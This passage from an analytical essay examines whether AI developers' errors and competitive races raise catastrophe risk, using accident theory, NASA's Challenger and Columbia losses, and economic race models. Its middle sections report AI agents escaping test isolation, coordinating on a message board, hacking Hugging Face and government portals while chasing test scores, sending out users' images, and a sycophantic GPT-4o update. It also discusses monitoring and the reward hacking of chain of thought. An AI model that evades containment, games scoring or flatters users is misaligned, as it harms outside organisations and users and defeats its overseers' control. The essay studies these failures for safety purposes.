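The Trinity physicists only had to show that a bomb would fall far short of igniting the air, so they could be wrong by a large factor without endangering anyone. The Bravo team needed a roughly correct estimate of the bomb's yield. AI developers usually have neither a large safety margin nor an established theory for calculating one. They rely on tests instead, and if nobody thinks to test for an ability, their assessment leaves it out, just as the Bravo yield calculation left out lithium-7.

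### Normal accidents and high reliability

Colleagues can catch an expert's mistake before it becomes a disaster, but researchers who study organisations disagree about how reliable this safeguard is.

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts that he predicted catastrophic failures in hazardous systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways nobody planned, and trouble in a tightly coupled system spreads before anyone can step in. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open while the instruments gave partly contradictory readings. The operators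 had been trained for the faults they expected, but not for this combination of them.

Perrow also thought that managers of such systems face conflicting demands. Operators need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but a local improvisation can cause trouble elsewhere, which is a reason to control everything from the centre.

A rival group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid among their cases. People in these high-reliability organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, report and study their near misses, and practise recovering from surprises. According to *Understanding and Avoiding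 AI Failures* (2021), such organisations can escape Perrow's dilemma by giving operators wide freedom while making sure everyone shares the same goals.

Both theories have weaknesses. Perrow's is hard to refute, because a plant with a perfect record may not have had its accident yet. His rivals studied organisations that had already succeeded, and many of those had plenty of practice. An aircraft carrier's crew lands planes day after day and can learn from small mistakes, but no AI company has had that much practice at releasing dangerous models.

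Perrow's theory predicts that even an AI company with excellent staff will have serious accidents once it runs thousands of agents that share tools and act faster than people can follow. A slightly too broad permission and an ambiguous instruction might each be harmless alone but disastrous together. Extra safeguards would help less than one might hope, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Loosening the coupling would be better, for instance by cutting network connections or making agents wait for approval. A company that used one model offline to answer written questions would have a much lower risk of such accidents.

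High-reliability theory predicts that a company whose engineers report every near miss, and can halt a training run without asking permission, will have far fewer accidents than a company with similar models whose engineers keep quiet. But engineers can only report a near miss if they recognise it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted in 2023 that most AI developers could tell which measures made their systems safer overall, and thought developers were relying mostly on intuition and authority. If that is still true, a company could copy every habit of an aircraft carrier's crew and still miss the dangers peculiar to AI.

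### How NASA got used to a known fault

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would fail in freezing weather. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

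Perrow did not count this as a normal accident, because he thought serious management failures had caused it. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the O-rings. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how they came to misjudge the danger rather than recklessly ignoring it. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so they believed they had fixed the problem. Some damage happened in such unusual circumstances that they did not expect it to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that it seemed a normal part of how the shuttle worked. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a departure from the standard so often that it becomes the new standard.

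The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster encouraged them. But even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. So 24 safe flights were not enough to tell a safe shuttle from one likely to kill its crew within a few years.

NASA's formal reviews did not correct the mistake, although they had four levels and anyone could challenge the evidence. The reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information and analysis, so at each review they approved what the engineers had already accepted. Everyone at the agency knew about the erosion. By the night before the launch, as Barkett and colleagues put it, the burden of proof had reversed, and the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe.

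After the disaster NASA transferred or retired managers, tracked faults more closely, and brought more engineers and astronauts into its reviews. It also set up a new safety office but gave it no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* was lost after foam struck it during launch. Foam had also come loose on earlier flights. A few days after the accident, the programme manager held up a piece and said, "We were comfortable with it."

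Vaughan's account predicts that staff at an AI company will gradually become less alarmed by bad test results. Suppose a model tries to get round its restrictions in one of every 1,000 tests. The staff investigate, add a filter and release it, and nothing bad happens. The next model does it in three of every 1,000 tests, and the staff compare it with the previous model instead of their original standard. After several more releases, 50 in 1,000 might seem normal, though nobody has broken a rule. Signs of this would include a company loosening its safety thresholds as its models approach them, and managers citing earlier harmless releases as proof that the next one is safe.

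Barkett and colleagues believe this drift is already under way at frontier developers. Their evidence for how often drift leads to disaster is weak, because they chose three cases in which it did, and they accept that such cases cannot show how often this happens. Many organisations tolerate small faults for decades without coming to harm.

### Which mistakes come to light in time

Correcting mistakes as they appear works if the evidence arrives before the harm becomes irreversible. Those who object that people find and correct most mistakes can point to Tegmark and Bostrom, who found the flaw in the RHIC argument, and to software companies, which routinely release a product, watch what goes wrong and repair it. But Bravo's designers learned about lithium-7 from the explosion itself, in time for later tests but too late to protect the fisherman.

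AI decisions vary greatly in this respect.

| Decision | Likely first sign of a mistake | Can the developer still put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a chatbot's manner | Complaints within days | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| Using AI-written code in a product | A failed test or a fault in use | Usually, by replacing the code |
| Giving a few approved customers access to a hosted model | Misuse by one of them | Usually, by withdrawing access |
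| Training agents with internet access | An attack on an outside system | Only if people can contain the attack |
| Using a model to help build its successor | A flaw in the successor, perhaps after release | Only while the developer controls every copy |
| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | Someone uses it to do harm | No |

The objection is sound for the first three decisions, which resemble most of what AI companies do every day, but it fails for the last. Training agents with internet access is harder to classify. If a weak agent escapes, its developer gets a useful warning, but a much stronger one might do irreparable damage the first time it escapes, and the developer may not know which kind it has until then.

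A company that uses a model to build its successor has more time to find flaws while it keeps both models in-house, but the time helps only if somebody looks for flaws and can recognise them. If the older model also helps to test the newer one, both may miss the same problem, and customers may be the first to discover it.

Early evidence of a danger helps only if people act on it. NASA had years of warning about the shuttle's O-rings but took the shuttle's safe returns as reassurance. An AI company can make this mistake less likely by writing down, before it tests a model, which results would make it stop. If its managers choose the limit after seeing the results, they can always choose one the model passes.

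## Mistakes recorded at AI companies

OpenAI and some of its rivals have published accounts of their own mistakes. These accounts are the most direct evidence for premise 2 because they concern the companies the argument is about. They describe slips in code, a launch that went ahead despite testers' doubts, tests that reached the outside world, and a break-in that a government learned about almost three months late.

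### Slips in code

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to write text that people liked (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Paid labellers compared samples of the model's writing. A second model learned to predict their choices and gave each new sample a score, called the reward. Training then adjusted the first model to write samples with higher rewards.

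A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards the lowest possible ratings. A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the same bug also reversed a term that controlled how far the text could stray from ordinary English, so the model stayed fluent. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only text of that kind.

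The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the bug only after the run had finished. The labellers had no way to stop it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker halt the production line. The bug did little harm, because the model could only write text and OpenAI had not released it.

A more recent mistake, at OpenAI, lasted much longer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good but hides what it is doing. According to *AI News*, a second-hand summary on the community site Skool, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some training runs had accidentally rewarded the reasoning, against its own policy. The mistake affected several releases, from GPT-5.1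 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI said it had found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative, and asked three outside groups to check.

### Overruled doubts

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. A week later OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described what had gone wrong.

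OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery to check their impression. The managers relied on the test and trial results and launched the update. OpenAI has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

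The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because people tend to like flattery and will often give a flattering model good ratings. Like the engineers before the *Challenger* launch, the testers had a worry they could not put into figures, though the stakes were far lower.

OpenAI saw the problem within two days. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and nobody knows how many of them took bad advice in those few days. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch in future, even when the metrics look good.

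### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Staff had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions so they could measure the models' full ability. They relied on isolation instead, intending each agent to work alone without internet access.

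The isolation failed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the test would be scored.

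OpenAI had several chances to prevent this, as the timeline published by OpenAI makes clear.

| Date (2026) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchange messages and reach the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | Scan OpenAI's internal network | Responders trace an alert to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overload an internal service until it fails | Responders find that agents had taken control of the service, and shut it down |
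| 7–8 July | Reach the internet again | OpenAI repairs the faults it knows about and restarts the tests |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces a break-in; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | Attack OpenAI's research systems | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it links the two attacks |

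The most obvious mistake came on 27 June, when the staff on call let a cybersecurity test continue even though responders knew that its agents were scanning the network and exchanging messages. The staff may have had too little information or authority, or they may have misjudged the danger. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

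In another failure, a warning did not get beyond the team that first saw it. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise that agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet by the next day.

OpenAI also had monitoring software that might have caught the attack. The software checks chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and it already covered many training runs and most of the coding that agents did inside the company, but not these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in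 mind.

The test made trouble more likely. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so the agents with little or no chance of succeeding honestly were the most involved. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be unusually persistent.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, stole passwords and keys, and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. OpenAI noticed nothing until eight days after the break-in began, when it received an alert about a second attack, this one on its own systems. Without that second attack, it might have found out only when Hugging Face traced the intruders.

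OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day, and they differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

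METR's investigation provides good evidence about the agents but little about OpenAI's staff. Its seven agreed questions covered matters such as the agents' reasoning and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the agreed start of the period, but says that almost all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from the company's own account.

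Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two, but went back twice as OpenAI gave them more data, and substantially revised their findings both times. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their wording, but they stand by their conclusions.

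The three investigators had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some had lied. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI's terms, and wanted people who investigate AI to have the same access and independence as US plane crash investigators.

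### Misconfigured tests

Some failures had much simpler causes. OpenAI had hired Irregular, a security company, to test its models. According to OpenAI, a configuration mistake gave a model internet access during one of these tests, and the model broke into a real website. Irregular found no damage beyond the site's own data. It paused the tests, and the affected parties received a warning.

Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers in the same test environment. So one contractor's mistake can affect several companies at once. The earlier calculation about 50 risky decisions assumed that mistakes happen independently, but developers that share a supplier may go for a long time without an accident and then have several together. Outside testers, whom many people want to check the developers' work, can also introduce risks.

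Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that the company's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The tests were meant to find out whether the models were dangerous, but the people running them exposed outsiders to that danger.

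### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's slowest recorded response was to a break-in by one of its agents at an Australian government website. In June 2026, while researching medical spending, the agent failed to get private data from another Australian agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

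The break-in took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, during a review of what the company called "billions" of training and test runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, about four weeks after that.

The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's security staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute, so the government was slow as well. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's staff had used AI to write parts of the email. Critics asked why OpenAI had not raised the matter on 1 September, when Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister.

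OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI przeprasza*, by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports his explanation that staff had treated the break-in as a technical problem and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This is a believable mistake for well-meaning engineers. They reported a weakness in a website the way security researchers usually do, although their own company's agent had exploited it. Apparently nobody with a broader view asked whether OpenAI should tell a government directly. OpenAI accepted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

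The known damage was small. The agent read some program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records. But the weakness remained in the portal for almost three months, and anyone else could have found it. A warning in June would have let Services Australia fix it sooner.

Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify people before it fully understood an incident. The next case suggests that OpenAI has become better at reporting incidents but not yet at searching its old records. On 29 September it discovered that its agents had also got into a New South Wales government website, and it told the state within about 48 hours. But that break-in had happened in June as well, so OpenAI took more than three months to find it.

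Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says that OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that the company has notified dozens of organisations, some of which asked it not to name them. OpenAI also found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and sent it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but OpenAI admits that their consent did not cover what the agents did.

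### Why there is no error rate

Almost everything known about these mistakes comes from the companies that made them. No developer publishes a count of the decisions in which people could have erred, so an error rate can't be calculated from published information.

The count of errors is incomplete too. A company can report only what it finds, and it finds more when it looks harder. OpenAI's long list of incidents may mean that its agents misbehave more than its rivals' do, or only that it has searched more of its records. According to TVN24, Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had checked hundreds of millions of records for break-ins at Australian government sites and found none. That is reassuring if the search could have recognised one, but outsiders cannot check. Companies also decide what to publish. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku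 agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosure is still voluntary in Australia, though the government plans to make it compulsory.

Even with perfect records, the error rate would depend on what one counted. Suppose a company reviews two billion runs and finds 100 break-ins, or one in 20 million runs. Suppose also that all 100 resulted from four bad decisions about how to contain the agents, out of 40 such decisions by managers. Then the managers were wrong one time in ten. Premise 2 is about the people, so the relevant figure is the managers' error rate, which nobody outside the companies can calculate.

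The record shows that skilled staff at well-funded companies made serious mistakes, and that in several cases they had a warning or a suitable safeguard and did not use it. This is enough to refute the claim that such mistakes almost never happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen or whether they are becoming more common.

### Small harms, or early warnings?

An optimist can point out that nobody is known to have died or suffered serious injury in any of these cases. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. After the Hugging Face attack, it locked away the research model, paused some training, changed its rules and let outsiders investigate. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare portal but reported the next break-in within two days. It says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face attack.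 On this view, the companies, like aircraft carrier crews, are learning from small mistakes before they face large ones.

A pessimist can answer that the companies' precautions did little to keep the harm small. The attack on Hugging Face died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI noticed anything. METR does not know why so many ended then. The agents were pursuing a better score on a test, which did not require destroying anything. More capable agents pursuing something more harmful could have done far more damage in a week. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

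The optimist has the better case on GPT-4o, because users could see the problem and complained, and OpenAI still controlled the model. The pessimist is more convincing about the break-ins, because OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack after the victim did and found the Medicare break-in only by searching old records. The quick reforms are a good sign, but a company can fix one fault and still miss the next, as OpenAI did in the first week of July.

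Better data could settle more of this disagreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a full investigation should answer, including whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause of the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If the agents would have stopped short of serious damage, that partly explains why the harm was small and it may be small again, but if they simply had no reason to go further, it was luck.

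Developers could also publish a log of their alerts that shows how long staff took to respond, whether they stopped the run, and what happened if they let it continue. If the optimist is right, staff should catch a growing share of problems before they affect outsiders, even as the models improve. The pessimist would expect detection times to stay the same or lengthen while each missed problem does more damage.

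Comparing two independent searches would help estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that Transluce, an outside research group, found evidence of a failed attempt, apparently by an OpenAI agent, to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI was still investigating.

Suppose a company finds 40 incidents, outsiders find 10, and 8 of those 10 are already on the company's list. The company has then found about 80% of all incidents, so the true total is around 50. If only 2 of the 10 are on its list, it has found about 20%, and the total is around 200. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. The estimate assumes every incident is equally easy to find, which is unlikely here. Both searches will tend to find the conspicuous incidents and miss the quiet ones, so the true number would probably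 be higher than the estimate.

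## How competition makes developers take more risk

The companies' own accounts of their mistakes don't show whether rivalry caused any of them. Premise 3 is that competition leads developers both to make more mistakes and to accept dangers they can see. Researchers have modeled the second effect mathematically. The developers in these models know the risks and never miscalculate, so any danger comes from their incentives.

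### A race between equals

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

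When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. When it is close to zero, the teams are nearly equal in capability, so the one that skimps most on safety wins.

A second number, the enmity e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

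In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Every team is then in the same position, so they all choose the same s. We can find s by considering a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ.
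- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

When μ = 2 and e = 1, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 0.005, which is a gain of 0.005. With two teams, it also loses 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 from the cut, so it has no reason to make it, and the risk of disaster is zero. With five teams, it loses only 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002, and further cuts remain worthwhile until safety has fallen to 0.4, where the risk of disaster is 60%. A team loses less by being careless when it has more rivals, because its own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and any one of five teams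 usually loses.

### Why knowing more can be worse

Now let each team know its own capability x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. They need the advantage more, and they win so rarely that the extra danger costs them little. The most capable team still wins, but it will have cut its own safety too unless it happens to be very capable. If μ is no larger than en − e + 1, the overall risk of disaster is

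1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

Finally, let every team know every capability. The best team wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough to discourage the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ. That is worth doing only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. So the leader can afford safety of Δ/e and no more. If μ is at least e, the overall risk is

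1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

With μ = 2, these formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Two teams that don't know how capable either of them is are safe because each has to assume that it is average. Once they know more, a weak team may learn that it is weak, or a leader that its rival is close behind, and either discovery is a reason to cut corners on safety. The leader's average advantage is 2/3 with two teams but only 1/3 with five, so a leader in a crowded race can seldom take many precautions without risking its lead.

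Halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20% if five teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, but only from 67% to 45% if they know each other's. Frontier developers today are closer to the second case, because they can compare their released models on public benchmarks within days and their leads are short.

In models of a race, information about a rival can reduce danger as well as increase it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. In their model, a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners.

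### Three labs and a common rule

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, and the numbers have no units. Gan's November working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models a similar race using months and percentages. Three labs each decide what share of their compute to spend on building stronger models. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Going more slowly leaves more time for safety research, which makes later models less dangerous.

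Gan asks how much safer one month of delay must make the world before a lab accepts it. In the main calculation, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a lab because it is impatient, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize improve. That makes 2.75%. But the lab bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, since the rest falls on its two rivals. It will therefore wait a month only if waiting cuts the total danger by 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (These are percentages of cumulative hazard, the danger added up over time. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H).)

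A rule that slows all three labs equally leaves their odds of winning unchanged, and it can be set with the danger to all of them in mind. Under such a rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the danger by 0.25%. The racing labs would need a cut 33 times as large to accept the same delay.

| Case | Compute spent on stronger models | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
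| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on stronger models, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed for labs to choose that split. So the model isn't evidence that labs are racing or that a catastrophe is likely. It is useful for comparing the rows, but the comparison depends on assumptions about how fast safety research pays off. If safety research achieved nothing, labs in the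 model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

The common rule in the third row is also close to a halt. Labs would spend less than a thousandth of their compute on stronger models, and progress would come mostly from growth in compute, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

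The model can't be fitted to races that would take less than about 13 months at full speed, because no prize, however sensitive to speed, makes spending 50% of compute on stronger models the labs' best choice. A short race concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month is riskier and getting through them faster has a safety benefit. If Gan keeps the prize's original sensitivity to speed, labs in a 9- or 12-month race spend 95% of their compute on stronger models, the most the model allows.

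The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and bearing only a third of the danger would then push each lab past 50% even if there were no prize for speed. Gan notes that AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10% in surveys, but the respondents were not asked about a race at full speed, where the risk is presumably higher.

The prize's share of the danger is less certain than the table suggests. Removing the reward for speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan does it first, but only a further 39% if Gan has already made each lab count all the danger it creates. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. Competition matters at both risk levels, but at 25% the larger problem is that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates.

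In the model, one lab can do little to make the race safe by setting an example. If it drops to the share in the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

### Publishing everything, or auditing everyone

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab published its capability research immediately, they would all work from the same latest research. No lab could get ahead, so moving faster would bring no advantage. Each lab's research would also add to a danger they all faced, so each would have reason to take all of that danger into account.

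Real publication would fall short of the sharing the model assumes, because a lab would keep a head start if it published a few months late or kept its best work private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings too. The catastrophe it considers is the labs themselves losing control, so the result doesn't cover outsiders who use published research to make a weapon. For an AI system that could help someone make a pathogen, the danger of misuse might easily outweigh the benefit of a calmer race.

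Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from hurrying as before. Audits could still push labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but in the model the labs respond by raising the share they use for stronger models from 50% to 75%. If the labs used the same 25% for safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

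The model shows how safer technology can encourage a faster race, as better brakes can encourage faster driving. It doesn't show that audits are useless, because a fall from 75% to 54% would be very large if the numbers were right, and the model leaves out an auditor's chance of catching a mistake.

### Races in which rivals can respond

In Armstrong's model, teams can't react to one another, and in Gan's, labs choose one pace for the whole race. Real companies can speed up or slow down when a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm can develop AI at a maximum rate of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate g as safety research progresses. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

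The outcome depends on the size of that danger, which they call the effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race at full speed, and they can't sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety.
- If it lies between that value and (1 − g)α, two outcomes are stable. Both firms may race, or both may keep pace with safety.
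- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer stable, but pacing is.

In one of their examples, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the hazard of 0.9 falls between the boundaries of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But a leader that slows down while its rival is determined to race earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

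These results are more hopeful than Armstrong's because danger can restrain the firms. This is partly because there are only two firms, so when the leader pauses, the frontier stops moving until the other catches up. With several developers within weeks of each other, as in 2026, a pause by one would hold back the frontier much less.

Armstrong's conclusion about information reverses if firms can respond to what they see, because a firm that knows about a rival's progress can slow down without fear of unknowingly falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh test this by letting firms hide new models for a fixed period before release. For intermediate hazards, the firms can sustain pacing only if this period is short enough, since a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone notices. Companies now use unreleased models for their own research, so this is a serious obstacle to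 voluntary pacing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that the other may be reckless and never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, even if neither is reckless. If trust is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, quicker detection of a rival's stopping has a drawback, because each firm may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop. Transparency may therefore do harm at first if it speeds up detection only a little.

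*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed when there are more firms. Above a critical number, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

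A made-up example shows how this can be rational. A company believes that its rival's AI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster in which the company would lose 20. If it stays out of the race, it expects to lose 8. If it joins without changing the risk, and there is no disaster, it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 10, so its expected loss falls to 8 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 5. Joining is better than staying out, but both companies would be better off if nobody raced.

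Competitive pressure to sacrifice safety would help explain why some company leaders warn about AI and build it anyway. According to UChicago Harris, a company may want common rules for selfish reasons, because they relieve that pressure.

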